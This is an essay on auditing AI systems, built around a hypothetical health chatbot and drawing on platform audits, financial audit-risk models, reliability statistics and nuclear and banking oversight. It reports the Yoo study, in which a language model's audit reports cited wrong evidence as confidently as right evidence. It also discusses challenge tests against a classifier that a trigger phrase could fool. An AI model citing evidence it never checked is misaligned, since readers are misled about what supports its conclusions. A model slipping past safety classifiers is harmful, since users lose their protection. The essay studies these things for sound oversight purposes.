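### Examining the process as described

TikTok tells users why it shows them videos. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which the explanation "You commented on similar videos" appeared on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok provides explanations would have passed it, and one who used the explanations to learn how the system works would have been misled.

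Facebook and Instagram must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that this option didn't stay selected, and Holznagel notes that EY, the auditor, raised no objection. EY's report describes some testing, such as inspecting a submission through Facebook's tool for reporting illegal content and confirming that an automatic receipt followed. EY doesn't say whether its auditors tried different interfaces, inputs or dummy accounts.

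Solarova and colleagues propose testing platforms with simulated users. To check whether a platform shows minors advertising based on profiling, which the law forbids, an auditor could create accounts that behave like teenagers' and record which advertisements appear. This is much better evidence than a policy against such advertising, but earlier research that they cite found that small choices, such as session length or account settings, can change the conclusion. The auditor should therefore publish those choices and repeat the test with different ones.

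People at a company with this problem tend to give different answers to the same question. At the health company, the written procedure might require a doctor to review every change to the blocklist, while the engineer who makes the changes has never met the doctor. The auditor can ask the doctor and the engineer separately to describe the last change, then trace that change through the records.

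### What the platforms' auditors found

In the first audits, 18 of the 19 services received adverse or qualified opinions, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Audit firms that wanted only to please their clients would presumably have issued more clean opinions.

The number of negative opinions doesn't show whether auditors examined the right things, though, because a platform can fail on one obligation out of dozens. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*, which covers the second round, found that content moderation drew the most negative opinions. Terms and conditions, tools for reporting illegal content, and transparency reports were also common problems. Regulators, meanwhile, were concentrating on risks to society, where an auditor has to judge whether a platform identified the right dangers and did enough about them.

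A negative finding is also useless if nobody acts on it. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that a platform with deficiencies must correct them, document the corrections and undergo another evaluation. After FTI's critical report, X did not work towards FTI's recommendations and hired a new auditor, BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). There can be innocent reasons to change auditors, but the new auditor should start with the previous list of corrective actions and check each of them in practice. Letting companies choose their own auditors is a wider problem. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once factories no longer picked and paid them.

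### Evidence that somebody invented

Honest auditors can make all of these mistakes. In March 2026 a writer using the pseudonym DeepDelver made a more serious accusation against Delve, a start-up that sells software for passing security and privacy audits. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's controls over such matters. Businesses routinely ask for one before they trust a supplier with their data.

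*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026) reports DeepDelver's allegations that Delve generated fake compliance reports, skipped major requirements and used supposedly American auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills. Some of Delve's clients handle Americans' health data. Drawing on a leaked spreadsheet, DeepDelver examined 494 SOC 2 reports and said that 493 were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

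Delve's founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, deny the allegations. They say a malicious actor bought the service under false pretences, stole company data and mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* quotes Kaushik as conceding that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". He apologised to customers, offered them free repeat audits and security tests, and said Delve had a new network of auditors. By April 2026 the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had parted ways with the company, and the allegations were still in dispute.

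Delve also argues that every compliance platform uses policy templates. Templates could explain why hundreds of reports contain the same policies, but not identical test results, if there were any, because different companies have different systems and faults.

Auditors can look for this lack of variation. Suppose the health company tests five versions of its output classifier, each on a fresh set of 100 dangerous drafts, and each version's true block rate is 93%. Genuine scores would vary between the high 80s and the high 90s. The chance of getting the same score all five times is about one in 3,700, so five identical results are a good reason to ask for the underlying drafts. Auditors should take evidence directly from the system that produced it, not from a folder prepared by the company or its compliance software, and rerun a few of the tests. They can also phone the person whose name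 is on the form.

An audit report can cite worthless evidence even when nobody is lying, and AI makes this easier. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, using evidence from inside a second model. In one condition, Yoo secretly swapped in evidence that belonged to a different passage. The reports still cited it about as often, an average of 9.65 times each, compared with 10.13 for the right evidence. Human reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports as largely correct about the policy but seriously wrong in their use of evidence, and only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

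The model was far weaker than current models, and interpreting a passage is easier than auditing a company. But an audit firm that uses AI to draft its reports could easily repeat the experiment. It could add some of another client's records to the file, with that client's permission, and see whether the draft cites them. A human should also open a random sample of the citations, since a correct conclusion doesn't prove that anyone checked the evidence.

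### Better inspections or more measurement

Defenders of inspection can reply that nearly all of these failures happened because auditors didn't check what happens in practice. FTI worked under the same law as EY and KPMG, tested more and found many more problems, although Holznagel allows that X, which FTI audited, may comply less than other platforms. Evidence from the injury trials also supports inspecting in person. On this view, bad audits should be improved with test accounts, unannounced checks and records that auditors pull themselves.

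Defenders of measured outcomes can answer that an auditor may test every control and still not know whether anyone is safer. Levine and colleagues needed injury counts to show that inspections help. The remedy that Solarova and colleagues recommend is also closer to measuring outcomes, since it uses simulated users to observe what a platform does, regardless of its procedures.

The second reply is convincing for harms that are common enough to count, such as advertisements aimed at minors. It is much weaker for fatal answers, which are rare enough to be hard to measure even in a trial with hundreds of companies. Measuring outcomes doesn't prevent fraud either, since a company willing to invent a test result could also invent its harm count.

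## Combining outcome and process evidence in one conclusion

By the end of an audit, the health company's auditor has counts of dangerous answers, results of challenge tests, release records and notes from interviews. Some of this evidence may conflict, and it has no common unit. Financial auditors combine such evidence using a short formula called the audit risk model.

### The audit risk model

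Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts containing a material error. In its simplest form, the model is

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own checks miss it. The first two depend on the company, so the auditor can reduce only detection risk, usually by checking more.

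The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, gives an example in *AS 2315*. An auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%, the worst case. If the controls are worthless, the auditor's checks can have at most a 5% chance of missing a material error. If the controls would stop half of such errors, that limit rises to 10%, because 0.5 × 0.1 is 5%.

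The same tradeoff applies to the health assistant. For each allowable chance, the last column below shows how many conversations doctors must read, without finding a dangerous answer, to support the limit of one in 10,000. These numbers come from the zero-failure rule.

| Control risk | Allowable chance of missing a breach | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 30,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 23,000 |
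| 30% | 17% | 17,900 |
| 10% | 50% | 6,900 |

An auditor with strong evidence that the safeguards work could therefore cut the reading from about 1,000 hours to 230. But good results from the reading can't replace tests of the safeguards. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* forbids auditors to infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts, and requires them to test the control itself.

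European auditors already apply the model to online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits under the Digital Services Act, requires auditors to analyse inherent, control and detection risk for each of a platform's obligations. For chat features built on large language models, its preamble advises auditors to assess the company's controls first, then choose tests based on how strong those controls are.

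### Where multiplication misleads

The PCAOB cautions that the model isn't a complete mathematical formula. One reason is that the product is the chance that an error exists and everybody misses it, but an auditor who has finished work and found nothing needs a slightly different probability, the chance that an error exists given that nobody found one.

Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, showed how far apart the two can be. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a material error, and that the controls, a review of trends and a detailed sample would miss it 30%, 40% and 25% of the time. The product is

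0.75 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 2.25%.

But the auditor would also find nothing in the 25% of cases where no error exists. Once nothing has turned up, the chance of an error is

0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.25) = 8.26%,

which is nearly four times as high. If the initial chance of an error is 99%, the product is about 3% and the true figure is 75%. Setting inherent risk at 100% looks cautious, but an auditor who really believed it would be certain of an error, and no clean sample could change that.

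Multiplying the terms also gives a misleading result when they depend on one another. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (*Research Summary 1*, Journal of Accountancy, 2000) imagine two firms with identical controls, one in a riskier business. The riskier firm has more and larger errors, so its controls are more likely to let one through. An auditor who rates the controls without considering the business will give both firms the same control risk. The health company could make this mistake by assuming that a classifier tested on its public app will do equally well in the version it sells to clinics, where users may ask harder questions.

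Auditors seem to know that the two risks are linked. In *Research Summary 2*, Messier and Austen (2000) asked 124 experienced auditors to rate both risks in eight cases, and the ratings tended to rise and fall together. They took this as a sign that auditors allow for the dependence, though some auditors may have let one bad impression influence both ratings.

In an AI audit, a second check adds least when it fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose the company's release test and the auditor's challenge test would each miss a faulty classifier 20% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, both tests miss it only 4% of the time. If the auditor borrows the company's test drafts, so that the challenge test misses whatever the release test missed, both still miss it 20% of the time.

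Using different people helps, but less than one might hope. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability by much less than it would have if they had failed independently. Some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

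### Clean months and challenge tests

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, lets the auditor combine both kinds of evidence without these mistakes. The auditor has to estimate how likely each result would be if a fault existed and if it didn't.

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the health assistant's output classifier has a latent fault, such as an odd phrase that makes it score any draft as safe. The fault shows only when somebody attacks the assistant, which happens in 10% of months. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that an attack always exposes the fault and that a sound classifier withstands every attack.

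A month then passes without trouble. A sound classifier was certain to have a clean month, and a faulty one had a 90% chance of it. The chance of a fault falls to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.98 ≈ 18.4%.

Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% chance that a system has a fault, and that a faulty system has a 0.9 chance of a clean month while a sound one is always clean. One clean month lowers the chance of a fault by less than two percentage points. For twelve clean months, the auditor replaces 0.9 with 0.9¹², or about 0.28, and the chance of a fault falls to 6.6%.

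Now suppose the auditor goes back to the start and runs a challenge test instead. A faulty classifier fails it 80% of the time. A sound one fails 5% of the time, perhaps because the testers misjudge a harmless answer. If the classifier passes, the chance of a fault is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%.

A passed test lowers the odds of a fault about as much as 15 clean months. Each clean month multiplies the odds by 0.9, so 15 of them multiply the odds by about 0.21. A passed test multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.95, which is also about 0.21. An auditor who has both a clean year and a passed test can multiply by both factors, which lowers the chance of a fault from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 1.5%.

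The result depends heavily on how often attacks come.

| Months with an attack | Chance of a fault after 12 clean months | Clean months worth one passed test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1% | 155 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 15 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 5 |
| 50% | 0.006% | 2 |

A clean year is stronger evidence than the test if attacks occur in more than about 12% of months. However, the health company has only two months of results for its new classifier, and two clean months would outweigh the test only if attacks occurred in more than 54% of months.

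The auditor won't know the attack rate exactly, which makes clean months weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody wants to attack the assistant and a 50% chance that attacks come in 20% of months. The average attack rate is still 10%, but twelve clean months now lower the chance of a fault only to 11.8%, because there may have been no attackers. The auditor should therefore search the logs for attacks. Under the assumptions here, a single attack that the classifier withstood would rule out the fault, while a month that the auditor knows had no attacks would provide no evidence either way.

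The initial 20% is a judgement. An auditor who started at 10% would end at 2.3% after a passed test, and one who started at 50% would end at 17%. A second pass lowers the chance from 5% to about 1% if the testers use new attacks, but the chance may stay at 5% if they rerun the old ones.

### The limits of testing

A test like this can show that a fairly common kind of fault is unlikely to be present, but it can't show that a system will almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper on software reliability is about software that must almost never fail. For airliners, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

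They considered a program that has run for some time without failing, and an observer who began with no opinion about how often it fails. If failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, then

chance of surviving a further period = time already survived / (time already survived + further period)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To give even odds on another billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. If the health assistant's new classifier has gone two months without letting through a potentially fatal answer, an auditor who knew nothing else could give even odds that it will go another two months, and only a one-in-seven chance that it will go another year.

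A strong prior belief could make up for limited testing, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing must have held essentially that belief before testing began.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for that belief in evidence about process. Suppose a company's development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product every time. For an observer with no prior opinion of the method, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of successes. Ten successes in ten attempts give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product isn't reliable enough. Adding a long failure-free test strengthens the evidence, but they didn't expect the combination to come close to the levels that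 airliners need.

An auditor can run simulated conversations much faster than anyone can fly aircraft, so the amount of testing required is less of an obstacle for a chatbot. But the results apply only to conversations like the simulated ones, and the rare fatal case may be one that nobody thought to simulate.

Littlewood and Strigini's more practical suggestion was to design systems that don't need software that reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants, for instance, did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms. The health company could add a simple fixed rule that displays an emergency number whenever a user mentions an overdose. The auditor could test that rule thoroughly, and a user's life would depend less on a classifier that nobody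 can prove to be nearly perfect.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The Bayesian calculation for the health assistant included only two possibilities, a sound classifier and a faulty one. But the failure rate could be anything, so a full calculation needs a probability for every possible rate. Few assessors have such detailed beliefs. If they choose a probability curve for convenience, they add assumptions they can't defend, and these may determine the answer when a test has produced no failures.

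*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that a self-driving car meets its designers' safety target. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after testing.

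When the test produces no failures, the least favourable curve has just two points. If the car met its target, it only just met it. If it missed, its failure rate is barely above the limit the assessor wants to rule out, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. The resulting confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the initial confidence, ε the designers' target, p the limit, and n the number of miles without a failure.

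Zhao and colleagues applied this to the death rate of self-driving cars, for which Kalra and Paddock's method had required 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues assumed the designers were aiming for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the designers succeeded needs 69 million miles to reach 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as people, while one who is 10% confident beforehand needs 476 million.

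The saving depends on the initial 90% confidence. By the same formula, an assessor who began at 95% would need no miles. For the health assistant, it would normally take 60 million conversations without a fatal answer to support a limit of one in 20 million. If the auditor is already 90% confident that the true rate is a hundredth of that limit, about 15 million conversations are enough, or six weeks of traffic. At 10% confidence, the auditor would need 104 million, or more than ten months of traffic, so the company would have an obvious reason to argue for 90%.

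Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on past experience, mainly the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults. They think this is most realistic for simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. But Littlewood and Strigini had pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. By their formula, an observer would need eight successes out of eight to reach 90% confidence. Each success would have to be a car known to be 100 times safer than a human driver, and showing that for one car by the conventional method would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death.

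Because of this objection, an auditor shouldn't use the method to excuse a company from testing. The method is still a good way to show readers how much of a conclusion comes from data and how much from the auditor's opinion. The auditor can publish the results for several levels of initial confidence and let readers choose between them.

The method is also useful when a company changes its system. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no miles of its own. At 99% confidence B needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than A did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the calculation for A started from a strong belief that A had met its target, while the calculation for B starts only from the weaker belief that B is no worse than A. The health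 company has the same problem with its new classifier, because an auditor who is only fairly sure that it is no worse than the old one can't carry over the old one's ten months of results.

Even the worst-case calculation can be too optimistic if the tests aren't independent. For example, a thousand simulated users who all phrase their questions the same way may provide little more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when an assessor has some doubt about independence, a very long run without failures eventually lowers confidence.

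A company that can't justify much confidence in its system at first can limit the damage while it collects evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys self-driving cars in stages and uses safe operation at one stage to support stronger predictions for the next. The health company could similarly give a new classifier to 1% of its users first.

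### When the evidence conflicts

Outcome and process evidence can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations.

| Outcomes | Process | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The company kept its promise, and its safeguards are probably sound | Check that both kinds of evidence don't share a blind spot, then approve this version |
| Good | Bad | The company kept its promise, possibly through luck | Give no assurance about rare harms until the company has repaired the weakness and passed a new test |
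| Bad | Good | The company broke its promise, and its procedures don't address the harm | Recheck the count, then trace harmful cases back to the safeguard that should have stopped them |
| Bad | Bad | The company broke its promise and may be unable to fix the problem by itself | Report immediately and recommend restricting the system |

Companies are most likely to dispute the second row, because they can point to a clean record. Suppose the health assistant has had twelve clean months and its classifier then fails the challenge test. The failure multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, so the chance of a fault rises from 6.6% to 53%. Without the clean year it would be 80%, so the record counts in the company's favour, but a fault is still more likely than not.

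A missed safety step is more serious when the outcome is also bad. The PCAOB notes that a missed control doesn't necessarily lead to an error, since a payment without the required signature may still be proper. If one of the health company's updates has no sign-off, the company has a paperwork problem if the update passes when the auditor reruns the test, but if it fails, users have had only luck to protect them from its faults.

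In the third row, auditors may explain the harm away because everything else looked good. For example, every update might have a signed test and every version of the classifier might have passed, yet doctors confirm 1,300 dangerous answers in a month. The auditor could pull 50 of them and find that 20 concern children's medicine, which the release test doesn't cover. In that case, the staff followed a flawed procedure. The PCAOB requires financial auditors who find unexpected errors to revise their earlier risk assessment and change their remaining checks to match.

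An auditor shouldn't average the two kinds of evidence into one score. A company with excellent outcomes and a broken safeguard would get a middling grade, and readers would learn about neither. The European Commission's rules prevent this kind of averaging between obligations, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on a platform's legal obligations negative. But if nearly every platform gets a negative opinion, as happened in the first round, the overall result hardly distinguishes them, so readers need a separate conclusion for each claim.

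### Wording the conclusion

"The audit found no evidence that the assistant is unsafe" is a poor conclusion, because an auditor who barely looked could write the same sentence. The health company's auditor might write this instead, assuming that the sample supported the company's count and the classifier passed its challenge test:

> In November and December, the public app gave no more than one dangerous answer per 10,000 conversations. The auditor has 95% confidence in this, based on doctors' grading of a random sample from the complete logs. There is about a 4% chance that the output classifier has a fault that only an attack would expose. This assumes a 20% chance before testing and attacks in 10% of months. If the chance before testing were 50%, the result would be 15%. The auditor gives no assurance about the rate of potentially fatal answers. The system sends drafts to users unscored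 when the classifier takes longer than two seconds, and one user who reported an overdose at night waited 41 minutes for a human. These conclusions no longer apply if the company changes the model, the classifier or the assistant's standing instructions, if traffic exceeds 15 million conversations a month, or if an attack on the assistant succeeds.

The scope is limited to the named product and months to keep readers from applying the result to the version for clinics. A full report would also state the assurance level, so that readers know how much access the auditor had.

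The 95% describes the sampling method, whereas the 4% is the auditor's own degree of belief and would change if the auditor started from different assumptions. Zhao and colleagues stress that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, even though people use either to make decisions. The auditor should therefore state the assumptions behind the 4%.

When an auditor can't reach a conclusion, saying so is more useful than leaving the subject out. The European Commission requires platform auditors to explain what prevented them from reaching one. Here, fatal answers are too rare to measure in two months, and the auditor found two weaknesses in the defences against them.

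Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding state its conditions and lapse automatically when any of them stops holding. A software change is the clearest case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the software version the claim covers. The traffic limit is a condition because of the timeout, which the system has never triggered at its present load.

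The auditor should name a person responsible for noticing when each condition fails, because different people may see different failures. The company's release log can show a new classifier on the day it goes live, but a successful attack may be visible only to the people who read complaints. The company should tell the clinics that rely on the report as soon as a conclusion lapses.

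## Deciding how often to sample and when to inspect in depth

The health company updates its safeguards more than three times a day, so some of the auditor's conclusions could become outdated soon after the clinics read them. With one inspection a year, the clinics would rely on an old report for months, but nobody would pay for a deep inspection every week. The auditor can instead sample outcomes routinely and inspect in depth on occasions agreed in advance. American nuclear regulators and international bank supervisors have worked this way for more than 25 years.

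### The Reactor Oversight Process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has overseen nuclear plants through its Reactor Oversight Process since April 2000. Every quarter, each plant's operator reports the indicators listed in the NRC's *ROP Framework*, which include unplanned reactor shutdowns, coolant leakage and staff performance in emergency drills. The NRC colours each indicator green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. It also colours its inspectors' findings according to how much risk each problem adds, so a broken pump can count against a plant even if nobody has needed the pump yet.

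Every plant also gets baseline inspections "regardless of performance", as the NRC puts it. Inspectors look at areas the indicators don't cover, check that the operator reported its indicators accurately, and review how well the plant finds and fixes its own problems. Most plants get little more than this. GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants* reported that 87 of 93 reactors were in the top performance category in 2022.

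The NRC decides in advance how it will respond to each combination of colours. This is a simplified version of the matrix in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Indicators and findings | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| All green, or white findings that the operator identified itself | Baseline inspections only |
| Other white results | Also reviews the operator's analysis of the causes |
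| One yellow | Also checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| Several yellow, or one red | Inspects broadly, including the plant's safety culture, and may order a shutdown |
| Unacceptable performance overall | Orders a shutdown |

A follow-up inspection continues even if the operator's results improve. If an indicator returns to green before inspectors have finished, the NRC replaces it with a finding of the indicator's previous colour, which stays open until the inspectors are satisfied. An operator that discovers a white problem itself stays in the top category, so it has less reason to hide the problem. NRC staff who want to depart from the matrix need approval from the agency's most senior manager, who must tell the commissioners. The NRC can also send extra inspectors after an unusual event, even to a plant that is performing well.

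Baseline inspection works only if inspectors examine the right things. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had been under this scheme for nearly two years when its staff found the hole in the reactor lid.

### The Basel traffic lights

Banks must hold capital to absorb trading losses, and supervisors let some of them calculate the amount with their own risk models. A bank could save money by using a model that underestimates its losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, therefore requires a regular check called backtesting.

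Each day the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Supervisors count exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (originally called yellow), and ten or more in the red zone.

A sound model has 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but chance can raise its count in a given year or lower a poor model's count. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities of these outcomes.

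| Days on which losses stay within the forecast | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, but it still stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time. The Basel Committee concluded that no single pass mark would pass every sound model and catch every poor one, so it added an amber zone for results that could come from either. Supervisors should invite the bank to supply more information about its model before they act on an amber result.

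A bank has to hold more capital as the number of exceptions rises. Supervisors multiply the model's capital figure by 1.5 in the green zone, by between 1.70 and 1.92 in the amber zone, and by 2 in the red zone. If two banks' models give the same figure, the one with ten exceptions has to hold a third more capital than the one with four.

After a breach, supervisors want to know what happened on each bad day, so the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires the bank to document and explain every exception. Some exceptions have innocent explanations, such as trades made during the day, which the model isn't designed to forecast. Banks therefore count exceptions twice, once using their actual results and once using the results they would have had with the previous day's positions, and use the higher count. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its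 record by leaving out data. If the model has severe basic problems, the supervisor can forbid the bank to use it.

The Basel Committee also requires a test of the model's workings. Each trading desk compares the daily profit or loss that the risk model calculates with the figure from the bank's main pricing systems. If the two differ too much, the desk loses the right to use the model, however few exceptions it has had.

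### Setting thresholds in advance

In its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), the Basel Committee admitted that its test was weak but preferred "a clear framework, though limited and imperfect" to pure judgement. An AI auditor has the same reason to choose thresholds before seeing any results, since otherwise every bad month will lead to an argument about whether the company was unlucky.

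Suppose doctors spend about 36 hours each month reading a random tenth of the conversations that the health company's automated grader flags. The grader catches 90% of dangerous answers. If the assistant gives its usual 800 dangerous answers a month, the doctors should find about 72 in their sample. If it gives the promised maximum of 1,000, they should find about 90. The auditor therefore starts the amber zone at 90 and the red zone at 110.

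| Average dangerous answers per month | Green (up to 89) | Amber (90 to 109) | Red (110 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98% | 2% | Almost never |
| 1,000 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 1,300 | Under 1% | 24% | 75% |

If nothing changes, the company will get an amber result by chance about once every four years. If the average jumps to 1,300, the auditor will almost certainly notice within a month.

This sample lets the auditor detect changes with little effort, but it leaves out whatever the grader misses. If an update reduced the grader's catch rate from 90% to 72%, the sample would still contain the usual 72 dangerous answers even if the total had risen to 1,000. The auditor therefore still has to check some unflagged conversations, and should do so again whenever the company changes the grader. The auditor can also apply the rule about missing data and treat any month with incomplete logs as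 amber.

### Conclusions that expire

A 250-day count would often mix several versions of an AI system, because an AI company can replace its model in a day, while a reactor keeps the same basic design for decades. Banks face a milder form of this problem when they introduce a new risk model, and the Basel Committee requires a year of backtesting results before a supervisor approves one. The health company could similarly run a new classifier on last year's conversations before release, although some of those conversations would have gone differently with the new classifier in place.

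Brundage and colleagues recommend audits once or twice a year, and a separate review whenever a company releases a model, completes a round of training or has an incident. They also recommend using software to monitor the live system's settings and behaviour, and how people use it.

Under a proposal called "live certification", audit conclusions can lapse. The company would keep an up-to-date record of the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the auditor would flag or downgrade the conclusion after a material change, pending a review. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes, and a public tracker could show the current status of each company's audit. Aviation similarly requires an organisation to apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

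Deciding which changes are material is hard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed threshold, and they warn auditors against overreacting. If each of the health company's 1,200 updates a year invalidated the auditor's conclusion, it would rarely hold for a whole day. But if only big updates count, the auditor can miss small ones that add up. Suppose 20 updates each lower the output classifier's block rate by 0.1 percentage points. The rate falls from 92% to 90%, and the number of dangerous answers rises from 800 a month to 1,000, though no single update looks important. The auditor can detect this decline by comparing each new version with the last one audited, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

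### Triggers and random visits

The health company's auditor could agree the following triggers with the company at the start of the year. The numbers are illustrative.

| Trigger | Threshold | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| New model or classifier | Any replacement | Suspends the conclusion, repeats the challenge tests and measures the harm rate again |
| Changed safeguard | A block rate one percentage point below the last audited version's, or any change to the timeout | Tests the safeguard and traces who approved the change |
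| New user group | A new language, age group or type of clinic reaches 1% of conversations | Samples that group separately |
| Near misses | The escalation team prevents 250 potentially fatal answers in a month, compared with the usual 200 | Inspects the classifier and the team |
| Staff report | Any credible report that someone bypassed a safeguard | Interviews staff and pulls the records |
| Bad outcomes | Two amber samples in a row, or one red | Inspects every safeguard and tells the clinics |

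Only the last trigger depends on users receiving more dangerous answers. The others can prompt an inspection earlier, and most of them concern faults that might never show up in the monthly count.

Triggers work only for problems that somebody foresaw, so some deep inspections should happen at random. The auditor could hold a lottery each month with a one-in-twelve chance of an unannounced visit. The company would then have about a 65% chance of at least one visit a year, and it couldn't relax after a visit because the chance would be the same the following month. Random visits also show how well the triggers work. If inspectors find serious faults as often on random visits as on triggered ones, the triggers are missing serious faults.

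### A year of checks on the health assistant

This schedule is an illustration and not a recommended standard. A company whose product could do more damage would need more frequent checks.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Continuously | Software confirms that every conversation has a classifier score, and compares the live settings with the audited ones |
| Every month | Doctors read a tenth of the flagged conversations, and the auditor holds the lottery for an unannounced visit |
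| March, June, September and December | Testers attack the safeguards, overload a copy of the assistant and stage overdose reports at night; doctors read samples of unflagged conversations and of those about children's medicine |
| October | The auditor carries out the annual inspection, which includes tracing cases, matching updates to sign-offs, interviewing staff and reviewing the thresholds |
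| After a trigger | The auditor starts the agreed review within a week |

Suppose the doctors find 96 dangerous answers in May's sample, which is an amber result. The company has to explain each one, and the doctors immediately read a second random tenth of May's flagged conversations. If they find fewer than 90 dangerous answers in the second sample, the auditor records the amber result and continues with the normal schedule. If they find 90 or more, the auditor begins a full inspection, because a system that averages 800 dangerous answers a month would very rarely produce two such samples.

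The auditor should choose the attacks for the quarterly tests. If the health company ran its own challenge tests while an auditor watched, it could pick attacks it already knew how to stop. The NRC is giving up some of this control in its mock attacks on nuclear plants. It will stop leading them by 2028 and will then observe while plant operators run them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

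### Lighter inspection as a reward for a good record

After a year of green samples, the health company will probably ask for fewer inspections. The NRC recently accepted a similar argument from its own staff. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), Michael King, the agency's executive director for operations, supported cutting direct inspection hours by 38%. He pointed out that since 2000, events that could have led towards a serious accident had fallen by about 60% and sudden reactor shutdowns by about half. Yet the required inspection hours at a typical site had barely changed, from 2,165 a year to 2,012. His plan kept at least two resident inspectors at each plant and still covered every area that the NRC inspects.

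There are good reasons to inspect well-run plants less often. Inspectors have limited time, and they could spend more of it at worse plants. Operators also have more reason to perform well if it earns them fewer inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* adds that some inspections took up a lot of resources and found very little.

*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* approved much of the plan but called the comparison of hours somewhat misleading, because the hours had peaked at nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012. Crowell also opposed ending the team inspections of how plants find and fix their own problems. These inspections had produced no white findings in ten years, but he argued that their purpose was to check the system that catches problems while they are still small. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*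 also supported keeping them.

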